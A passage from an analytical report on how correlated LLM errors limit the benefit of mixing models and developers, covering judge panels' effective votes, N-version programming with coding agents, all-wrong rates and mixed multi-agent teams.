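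The most useful comparisons are therefore those within a single study, where the questions and the formula stay the same.

### From one model to two, and from one developer to two

Within studies, changing the model generally makes a larger difference than changing the developer. In the Fermi experiment, replacing a second answer from the same model with one from a different model cut the correlation from 0.91 to 0.59. Whether the two models came from the same family made no detectable difference. In Chen's study, which had no repeated models, using models from two developers instead of one cut the correlation by 0.07 on one set of questions and 0.02 on the other.

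Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation points the same way. They compared markets in which every firm used the same LLM, a random LLM from one company, or a random LLM from any of the five companies. Limiting firms to one company left somewhat more applicants without any interview than allowing all five did. But this difference was fairly small beside the effect of making every firm use the same model. (Firms with the same model presumably produced identical rankings, which makes that case look as bad as possible. Fresh runs of a model would vary a little.)

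If this is right, going from one model to two reduces shared mistakes more than going from one developer to two. A team with a planner on Opus 5.5 and a reviewer on Sonnet 5.5 would get most of the available reduction. Moving the reviewer to GPT-6.2 Astra would probably reduce shared mistakes a little further. The errors within each team would still be far from unrelated, even though both teams have a model score of 1 and the second also has a developer score of 1.

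The evidence for this is limited. Only the Fermi experiment measured the errors of repeated models, related models and unrelated models on the same questions, and it used small open models. Someone could repeat the comparison with current commercial models fairly cheaply, by running two Claude models and two GPT models twice each on a few thousand questions with known answers. The correlations also cover only mistakes in answers, not suspended accounts, outages or refusals, which are separate reasons to want a second developer. An average over pairs does not determine how many independent opinions a larger panel contains or how often all its members are wrong at once.

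### Programs written independently

Software engineers had a similar hope about human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. This makes the system more reliable if the versions fail on different inputs. Supporters of the method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

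In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

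To see whether the failures were independent, they worked out how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance. If version *i* fails on a fraction *pᵢ* of inputs, the probability that no version fails is the product of all the (1 − *pᵢ*) terms:

*P*₀ = Π(1 − *pᵢ*)

The probability *P*₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum, over all versions, of the probability that that version fails and all the others succeed. The probability of a joint failure is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Multiplying this by a million gives the expected number of joint failures.

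*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of N-version programming disliked the finding. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining of inaccurate statements about their work.

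Many of the students had different teachers, but they still made some of the same mistakes because certain parts of the problem were hard for everyone. This is a reason to doubt that different training alone would make LLMs fail independently.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini agent, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents ran 23 models between them and wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

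Twenty-seven of the 48 programs made no mistakes on the million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Ron and colleagues also compared the failures of each pair of programs. The table covers only pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs | Zero or negative correlation |
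|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) | 40 (27%) |

Changing the agent helped somewhat. The share of pairs with no positive correlation rose from 12% to 32%. But more than half of the pairs from different agents still failed on exactly the same inputs, which is a much stronger overlap than any correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 between chatbots. (An agent is only roughly equivalent to a developer here. OpenCode ran models from both Alibaba and Google, and some same-agent pairs are a single model writing in two languages.)

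The main cause was a geometry error made in programs by different agents and in different languages. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains them. In a few other cases, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and programs that interpreted it differently from the reference program failed when the numbers were very close to a threshold.

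None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests failed on any of the million inputs. Adding Codex to a team of faulty programs would have helped a great deal. It would have raised the number of developers by one, but so would adding another new developer's agent that made the circle error, which would not have helped against that error.

Ron and colleagues then tried a majority vote in every group of three programs, 17,296 groups in total. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which they regard as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The averages make the improvement look larger than it would be for most programs, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387. Two sound programs can outvote one like that, but a vote can't correct the circle error when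 two of the three programs share it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

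## How many independent opinions does a mixed panel contain?

If nine models vote on the same question and share many of their mistakes, their votes carry less information than those of nine independent voters. The effective number of votes estimates how many independent voters would provide the same amount of information. In the panels researchers have measured, it is usually between one and four, even when the panel has dozens of members.

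### From correlated errors to effective votes

Suppose that *k* models answer the same questions. Each answer scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and σ² is the variance of one model's scores. For a model that gets 20% of questions wrong, σ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Assume that every model has the same σ² and that every pair of models has the same error correlation, *r*.

The average of the *k* scores on a question is the share of the panel that got it wrong. If the errors are unrelated and the panel is large, this share stays close to 20% on every question, so the majority is almost always right. If the errors are strongly correlated, almost the whole panel is right on most questions and wrong on a few. The variance of this share measures how much it changes from question to question.

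To calculate it, add the *k* variances to the covariances of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is *r*σ², and divide by *k*²:

σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

For *n* independent models, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The number of independent opinions equals *k* when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *k* gives 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which rises towards 1/*r* as the panel grows but never reaches it.

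| Panel size | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| 30 | 4.41 | 2.38 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from nine models to 30 adds about a quarter of a vote.

The derivation assumes that the models are equally accurate. Their correlations can differ, as long as *r* is the average over all pairs. But the ceiling of 1/*r* then holds only if new members are as correlated with the panel as the existing members are with one another. Adding a model that makes very different mistakes could raise the number of independent opinions above 1/*r*.

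The effective number describes how precisely a panel's votes estimate an average, which matters when someone uses LLM judges to decide which of two systems is better. Hossain and colleagues studied a ten-judge panel that had 3.5 effective votes. They repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the responses that the benchmark marks as better. On one part of the benchmark, the preference was significant in 79% of the samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

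The effective number does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how accurate the members are and how their errors cluster. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
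| Three Gemini models | 3 | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% |
| These six and five small open models | 11 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The third panel has by far the largest number of effective votes, but the first is more accurate because it has no weak members. Shared errors still matter among panels of similar ability. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined 31,900 combinations of 30 models and found that combinations with more shared error gained less from voting, after controlling for the models' accuracy.

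### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a panel that looks diverse by count, with nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI, the main dataset, the judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

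To predict how an independent panel would do, Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each possible answer, depending on which answer is correct. Kohli made separate estimates for items with high, moderate and low agreement among people, then simulated nine judges that made errors independently at these rates and took their majority vote.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
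| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted under independence | About 94% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel's model score is 9/9 = 1.0 and its developer score is 7/9 = 0.78. Even its effective number of developers, which allows for OpenAI and Meta having two judges each, is 6.2. On MNLI, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and the vote was only 0.2 points more accurate than Qwen3-32B alone. (Someone choosing a judge in advance wouldn't know which one was best without labelled examples.)

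The shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Some of these errors are debatable, because the human labellers often disagreed. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 of the MNLI items, and 36 of those were among the third of items on which the labellers disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of labellers agreed.

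A better comparison for the nine-judge LLM panel's 2.2 to 2.5 votes is four to six votes rather than nine, which still leaves a large gap. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. The draws were independent, but some items are harder than others for everyone, and that alone makes errors correlate.

The result hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses, it was 1.99. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to only 72.2%.

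Several of these models are now old, but newer models' errors don't seem to be any more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a mean correlation of 0.56, higher than any of Kohli's averages.

Adding judges hasn't helped much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a panel of 32 models on the same three datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the panel's worth depends on its purpose. If the aim is to estimate how people's opinions divide, and not just to find the most common answer, the 32 judges do as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. By a third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, the panel matches 4.2 to 6.5 people.

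Kohli's panel also allows a direct test of the developer score. Keeping only the more accurate judge from OpenAI and from Meta leaves seven judges from seven developers, which raises the score from 0.78 to 1.0 but lowers the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Some fall is inevitable with fewer judges. However, seven-judge panels drawn from these nine average 2.09, so this panel is less independent than a typical one of its size.

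Removing Llama 4 Scout from the full panel lowers the effective number more than removing any other judge does, and GPT-4o-mini ties for second, although these two discarded judges look redundant by a count of developers. Removing DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large 3 raises the effective number slightly, even though each is its developer's only judge. The three most correlated pairs all consist of judges from different developers, and Claude and Gemini have the highest correlation, at 0.60. Kohli attributes this to the best judges tending to make their remaining errors on the same hard items.

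### More models or more developers

The formula can be split to show what a second developer adds. Suppose that a panel has *g* developers with *m* models each. Let *w* be the error correlation between two models from the same developer, and *b* the correlation between two models from different developers. Each model has *m* − 1 colleagues from its own developer and *m*(*g* − 1) from the others, so the effective number of votes is

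*gm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*w* + *m*(*g* − 1)*b*)

The formula agrees with the results of the product-description study by Scarinci and colleagues, which used 21 judges, three from each of seven developers. The correlations were *w* = 0.53 within developers and *b* = 0.34 between developers, so the formula gives 21 / (1 + 2 × 0.53 + 18 × 0.34) = 2.57 independent votes. Scarinci and colleagues calculated 2.6 from the average correlation over all pairs. With only one judge per developer, the formula gives 2.30, so the other 14 judges add about a quarter of a vote.

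The next table divides six models among different numbers of developers. The model score is 1.0 in every row.

| Developers | Models from each | Developer score | Votes if *b* = 0.34 | Votes if *b* = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 1.82 |

Going from one developer to six multiplies the developer score by six, but it raises the effective number of votes by 35% if *b* is 0.34 and by 11% if *b* is 0.46. In both columns, the second developer provides more than half of the total gain, which is one argument for setting the minimum at two developers.

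The last column is probably more realistic, because the drop from 0.53 to 0.34 in Scarinci and colleagues' study includes the benefit of changing the model. The 0.46 comes from the mixed question set in Chen's study, where *w* was also 0.53 but every pair had two different models.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) separates the two changes. On mathematics and science questions, the average error correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. For six votes, these figures give:

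| Six votes from | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| One model, asked six times | 1.36 |
| Six models from one family | 1.67 |
| Six models from six families | 1.79 |

Changing the model adds 0.30 votes, and changing the family adds another 0.12. A developer score would rate the first two panels equally, at 0.17. A model score would rate the last two equally, at 1.0, so it does not reflect the 0.12 gain from changing the family.

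By the same figures, the software team's five roles (one Fable, two Opus, one GPT and one Gemini) would have about 1.7 effective votes if they all answered the same question. Five copies of one model would have 1.3, and five models from five families would have 1.7. The calculation makes sense only for members that answer the same question. In normal use, the planner and the documentation writer don't vote on anything, so the team has no effective number of votes.

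All these examples assume that models from the same developer make more similar errors than models from different developers, which is true on average in most studies but not for every panel. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the three Gemini models had more effective votes than the trio from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (1.64 versus 1.41), despite a lower developer score (0.33 versus 1.0). They also had more effective votes on a second dataset (1.82 versus 1.37).

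The effective number also doesn't predict whether a vote will beat the best member. Scarinci and colleagues' panel had only slightly more effective votes than Kohli's, yet its majority vote reached 95.2% accuracy against 92.1% for its best judge. (Their method of accepting labels when the panel agreed with them flatters the panel somewhat.)

### When every model is wrong

A system that returns one of its members' answers is wrong whenever every member is wrong, whether it takes a vote, asks a judge to choose or uses a router to pick one model for each question. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. Chen uses this limit to work out the most that any such system could gain over its best member.

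The limit doesn't apply to a final model that writes a new answer, because that answer could be right when all the members were wrong. In a debate, the limit applies to the members' final answers, since they may correct themselves during the discussion.

It would be convenient to calculate the all-wrong rate from the error correlations, but Chen proves that this is impossible for three or more models. Consider two pools, each with three models, X, Y and Z, that answer four questions:

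| Question | Wrong in pool A | Wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as expected by chance. Every correlation is therefore 0, and the formula gives three effective votes for both pools. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in pool A and 25% in pool B.

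A perfect judge would therefore get every question right with pool A and three out of four with pool B. A majority vote would get only question 1 right with pool A, but the other three right with pool B. So two panels with the same accuracy, correlations and effective number of votes can perform very differently, and which one is better depends on how their answers are combined.

Real panels also have clusters of judges with correlated errors, which an average correlation doesn't reveal. In Hossain and colleagues' panel of ten judges, the majority chose the wrong response in 319 pairs. Leaving out one cluster would have made the majority right on 104 of them.

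Chen measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 developers on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The best single model got 83.6% right, so a vote or router could have beaten it by at most 11.2 percentage points.

Chen predicted the all-wrong rate from the correlations alone by assuming that a single hidden factor, such as difficulty, makes models fail together, and setting its strength to match the average correlation between pairs. The predicted rate was 2.1%, less than half the observed rate. Using the separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs raised it only to 2.3%.

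(The prediction requires the tetrachoric correlation. Chen had first used the ordinary one by mistake, which predicts 0.16% and makes the excess look about 32-fold.)

Chen attributes the excess to questions that every model gets wrong. If 3% of questions are like this and the models otherwise fail independently, adding models soon eliminates the other joint failures, but the all-wrong rate never drops below 3%. Correlations between pairs are a poor guide to this floor because many of the questions that two models both miss are ones another model could answer. Consistent with this explanation, the prediction was accurate for pools of two models and became steadily worse as Chen added more.

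The size of the excess is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems. Chen's 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, since a grading fault can mark every model wrong. On the project page, *CO · FAILURE*, Chen writes that "once the grading is right", shared blind spots "turn out to be rare" among frontier models. The study also excluded versions of the models built for extended reasoning, which might have solved some of the problems.

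The excess doesn't seem to come from including several models by the same developer. In a smaller pool of 15 models from nine developers, all 15 failed on 16 of 480 questions in the mixed set and 6 of 200 in MMLU-Pro. Chen reports that the observed rate was still higher than predicted when this pool was limited to one model per developer, but gives no figures for that case. The comparison also appears to use the ordinary correlation, which exaggerates the excess.

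Removing models from a pool can't lower its all-wrong rate, because if all 67 models get a problem wrong, so does every model in any smaller selection. If Chen had kept only one model from each of the 21 developers, the developer score would have risen from 0.31 to 1.0, but all 21 models would still have failed the same 17 problems, and possibly others.

Adding a model can never raise the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, even if the new model only guesses. A low rate is therefore unimpressive on multiple-choice tests. With four options, the chance that 50 random guessers all miss the right one is less than one in a million. Chen found no all-wrong questions among 130 multiple-choice science questions put to 52 models. When 18 models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, they all failed on 10 (12.7%), though the smaller pool may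 account for part of the difference. A panel of five LLM judges marked these answers, and the number of all-wrong questions ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many judges had to accept an answer. On 63 hard programming problems, where Chen tested the code by running it, 18 models all failed on 5.

A low all-wrong rate means that at least one model in the pool is usually right, but the majority vote can still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often had enough votes to win.

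## Do teams with more distinct models give better answers?

Teams with more distinct models sometimes give better answers. In several experiments, a team of different models beat a team of identical ones, usually by a few percentage points. In others, asking the best model repeatedly worked better than mixing it with weaker ones. The result depends on how good the added models are and how the system combines the answers. Most of the experiments also add a developer every time they add a model, so they can't separate the effect of more models from the effect of more developers.

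### Three doctors from three developers

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of three LLM "doctors" that discuss medical cases. The doctors take turns proposing a ranked list of diagnoses. A supervisor, also an LLM, comments on the lists and writes the final one after at most 13 turns. In three of the teams, one model plays all the doctors: OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the mixed team, each of these models plays one doctor. All the doctors receive the same instructions, and o4-mini is the supervisor in every team.

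The cases came from RareBench, a collection of about 500 rare-disease cases, and from DiagnosisArena, which draws on case reports in medical journals. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct diagnosis was first on the final list and the percentage in which it was in the top ten.

| Doctors | RareBench, first | RareBench, top ten | DiagnosisArena, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three o4-mini | 32.7 | 52.3 | 35.8 |
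| Three Gemini | 36.6 | 51.9 | 33.9 |
| Three Claude | 33.3 | 57.1 | 32.7 |
| One of each | 39.3 | 61.4 | 36.4 |
| One Gemini, no discussion | 37.6 | 56.4 | 20.0 |
| One o4-mini, no discussion | 31.8 | 53.1 | 32.1 |

The mixed team did best in every column. On rare diseases, it put the correct diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best team with one model playing all the doctors. On DiagnosisArena, the figures were 36.36% and 35.76%, a difference of one case in 165.

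One Gemini working alone also did better on rare diseases than three Geminis in discussion. Yuan and colleagues suggest that agents running the same model reinforce one another's errors. So the mixed team beat a single call to the right model by only 1.7 points for the top diagnosis, but by 4.9 points for the top ten.

o4-mini both took part and graded the answers, so Yuan and colleagues repeated the grading on RareBench with software that matches each diagnosis to a standard disease name. Every score fell because the software often failed to match correct answers that were worded differently, but the mixed team still came first.

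The supervisor complicates the comparison because the Gemini and Claude teams each had an OpenAI supervisor, and so contained two developers. If the supervisor counts as a role, the developer score is 1/4 for the all-OpenAI team, 2/4 for the Gemini and Claude teams and 3/4 for the mixed team. On the hardest 40 cases, Yuan and colleagues also tried the other two models as supervisor. The mixed team beat the best team of identical doctors under all three supervisors, by two, three and six cases. But replacing the o4-mini supervisor with Gemini raised the score of the three o4-mini doctors from 15% to 32.5%, a larger gain than any of those leads. Gemini alone scored 30% on these cases, so it may have helped because it contains more information about rare diseases, not because it makes different mistakes.

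The design also changes two things at once. Going from three copies of one model to the mixed team raises the number of models among the doctors from one to three, and the number of developers from one to three. Three different OpenAI models might have done just as well, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test such a team. (Counsel's experiment with business decisions had the same problem.)

### Choosing a model for each job

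In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose their models more carefully. They first tested 27 open models on five jobs (answering, revising, combining answers, planning and evaluating) in five subjects. Then, in four multi-agent designs, they gave each role to a model that had done well at that job in that subject.

The main experiment used four models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, two related models for coding and mathematics, and Mistral Small 3.1. In all four designs, the mixed version's average score across the subjects was higher than that of the best single-model version, by 2.3 to 5.7 points.

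A second experiment mixed an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-72B, with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model. The gains were much larger. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one design scored 23% with the chat model alone and 70% with both.

According to the paper's list of assignments, however, some of the "mixed" systems used only one model. In the debate design, the AIME version used the reasoning model as both debater and aggregator, which makes it the same as the version with the reasoning model throughout. Yet the AIME version scored 56.7% and the other 26.7%. Similarly, one of the medical systems used Mistral Small in both roles and scored 47.2%, against 41.6% for the all-Mistral version. Either the list is wrong or something other than mixing models produced these gains. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the larger gains are weak evidence that diversity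 helps.

Ye and colleagues also varied the number of candidate models from one to four. Scores in mathematics, coding and science generally rose as the pool grew, with one exception in science. But the pool can contain more models than the team uses. A designer with more candidates can pick a better one for each role and ignore the rest, so a larger pool should help even if diversity has no value in itself. Three of the four candidates came from Alibaba, so only one of the three additions to the pool can have brought in a new developer.

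To see how much the selection mattered, Ye and colleagues made five other assignments without using their test results. On a set of mathematics problems, three of these did slightly better than the best single-model system and one did slightly worse. The fifth scored only 24.8%. All five used four models from two developers in five roles, so each has a model score of 0.8 and a developer score of 0.4.

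### Quality against diversity

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the best-known case for mixing models, a design called Mixture-of-Agents (MoA). Several models answer the question, then other models read all the answers and write new ones, possibly over several layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers with GPT-4's own, a mixture of open models won 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

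In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the different models were necessary. They compared a two-layer mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which takes six answers from the best of those models and combines them in the same way. The same Qwen model combined the answers in both cases.

| System | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best member | 53.1% |
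| Average of the six members | 37.3% |
| Six different models, combined | 59.1% |
| Six WizardLM answers, combined | 65.7% |

Self-MoA beat the mixture by 6.6 points, although its six answers came from one model. Mixing lowered the average quality of the answers, because the weakest of the six models won only 25.4% of its comparisons. (Self-MoA wasn't a single-developer system either, since a Qwen model combined answers from Microsoft's WizardLM.)

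This doesn't mean that diversity is worthless. Li and colleagues also measured the quality and diversity of more than 70 sets of answers on each of three tests. Quality was the average accuracy of the models that supplied the answers. Diversity was the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct answers that depends on how similar their texts are. They then fitted the equation

*t* = *αq* + *βd* + *γ*

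where *t* is the accuracy of the combined answer, *q* is quality and *d* is diversity. They measured *q* and *d* in standard deviations, so *α* is the number of points gained when quality rises by one standard deviation and diversity stays the same, and *β* is the reverse.

| Test | Gain from quality (*α*) | Gain from diversity (*β*) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning about code (CRUX) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
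| Mathematics (MATH) | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality and diversity both helped on every test, but quality helped more. A designer who already has the best model usually has to give up some quality to get more diversity, which these figures suggest is often a bad trade.

Adding a second model can still help if it is about as accurate as the first. In one test, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B and then added a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate on its own, raised accuracy by around 2 points. Adding a DeepSeek coding model that was 5 points weaker lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, even though it also raised the number of developers from one to two.

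Mixing models did not always give the best result, even when they were of equal quality. Qwen2-7B scored 70.7% on the general knowledge test when it combined three of its own answers with three from Llama, compared with 71.3% when it combined six Llama answers and 69.0% when it combined six of its own.

In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) formed teams from 23 models and tested them on three sets of hard science questions. They used eight rules to pick the teams, such as choosing the most accurate models or those with the most varied errors. A vote, a judge or a router determined each team's answer. Adding models raised the chance that at least one member was right, but nearly always lowered the team's accuracy relative to its best member. On the largest set, Humanity's Last Exam, only teams drawn from a single model family beat their best member.

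This doesn't quite justify using one family, because Marjanović and colleagues compared each team with its own best member, and the best member of a weak family is easier to beat. The family teams were also fairly small, and smaller teams tended to lose less. The experiment does show that a correct answer somewhere in the team is of little use if the system can't find it.

### How good does the selector have to be?

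Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, propose that some studies favour mixed teams and others don't because the result depends on the selector, which is whatever picks the final answer. A mixed team produces some answers that are better than its strongest model would give and some that are worse, so it does better only if the selector is good enough at finding the better ones.

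Suppose that *M* is the average quality of the members' answers, which is what a random choice would give. *O* is the average quality of the best answer to each question, which is what a perfect selector would give. A real selector falls somewhere between them. Its quality, *s*, is the fraction of the distance from *M* to *O* that it covers, so the team's expected quality is

*M* + *s*(*O* − *M*)

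Now let *B* be the quality of the best single model. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that copies of this model give answers so alike that the selector has nothing to choose between, and therefore that a team of copies also has quality *B*. The mixed team is better when

*M* + *s*(*O* − *M*) > *B*

Subtracting *M* and dividing by *O* − *M* gives the threshold:

*s* > (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

If the best model has a quality of 0.80, the team's mean is 0.74 and the team's best answers average 0.86, the threshold is 0.06/0.12 = 0.5, so the selector has to get at least halfway from a random choice to a perfect one.

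| Selector quality | Mixed team | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Replacing a member with a weaker model can raise or lower the threshold. If the mean falls to 0.70 and the best answers still average 0.86, the threshold rises to 0.10/0.16 = 0.625. But if the weaker model sometimes solves problems that the others miss, the best answers might average 0.92. The threshold would then be 0.10/0.22, or about 0.45, which is lower than before the replacement.

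The assumption about copies is doubtful. In Marjanović and colleagues' study, the best single-model score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 29.4% with one answer per question to 36.5% when a judge chose among five answers from the same model. If copies vary, a good selector raises both teams' scores. Suppose the best answers from a team of copies average 0.83 instead of 0.80. With the other numbers unchanged, the mixed team wins only if 0.74 + 0.12*s* is greater than 0.80 + 0.03*s*, so the threshold for *s* rises from one half to two thirds. If the copies' best answers averaged 0.86, the mixed team could never win.

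Maryanskyy and colleagues gave three-member teams 42 tasks, including coding, ethics, creative writing and summarising. Three LLM judges compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than Opus alone. In most conditions, the same judges had also picked the team's final answer, so a judge's preference for a certain style could affect both the selection and the grading. Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with independent judges.

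| Team | How the final answer was produced | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges chose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet blended the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges chose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges chose | 0.929 | 0.726 |

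The mixed team did well when judges chose its answer, no better than Opus when the members voted, and badly when Sonnet blended the answers. Independent judges agreed on the direction of these differences but found them much smaller. The mixed team's lead over three copies of Opus shrank by 63%, from 0.298 to 0.111. The advantage of choosing over blending shrank by 53%, from 0.631 to 0.299. (The independent figures rest on only two judges. A third, GPT-4o-mini, called almost every comparison a tie, so Maryanskyy and colleagues left it out.)

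The comparison with Opus makes the first result hard to interpret. If GPT-5.4 was better than Opus at these tasks, a team with GPT-5.4 in it could beat Opus just by choosing GPT-5.4's answers. A team of three GPT-5.4 copies would have tested this, but the experiment included no such team.

The result for blending has a similar weakness. Sonnet wrote the blended answers, and the judges compared them with answers by Opus, a stronger model from the same developer, so some of the loss may come from the difference between the two models. Nobody blended the answers of the three Opus copies, so the experiment can't show that blending hurts mixed teams more than teams of identical models.

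Li and colleagues' results also fit the theory poorly. Maryanskyy and colleagues give blending a selector quality of about zero, which predicts that a blend will be about as good as its average member. In the six-model mixture, the average member won 37.3% of its comparisons, but the blend won 59.1%, more than the best member. A model that writes a new answer can apparently combine good parts of several, whereas the formula assumes that one answer is chosen. Maryanskyy and colleagues present their reconciliation as a hypothesis, and their general point that a mixed team needs a good way of using its best answers is more convincing than the formula.

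### When members read one another's answers

A mixed team can also lose its variety before an answer is chosen. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) compared teams whose members worked separately with teams whose members read one another's full solutions. The comparison used 11 optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through 100 cities, and a program scored each solution. The mixed teams combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

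The table gives the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the members interact instead of working independently.

| Design | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each member revises the previous member's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Members debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Members work separately, then one model combines the solutions | +0.012 | +0.016 |

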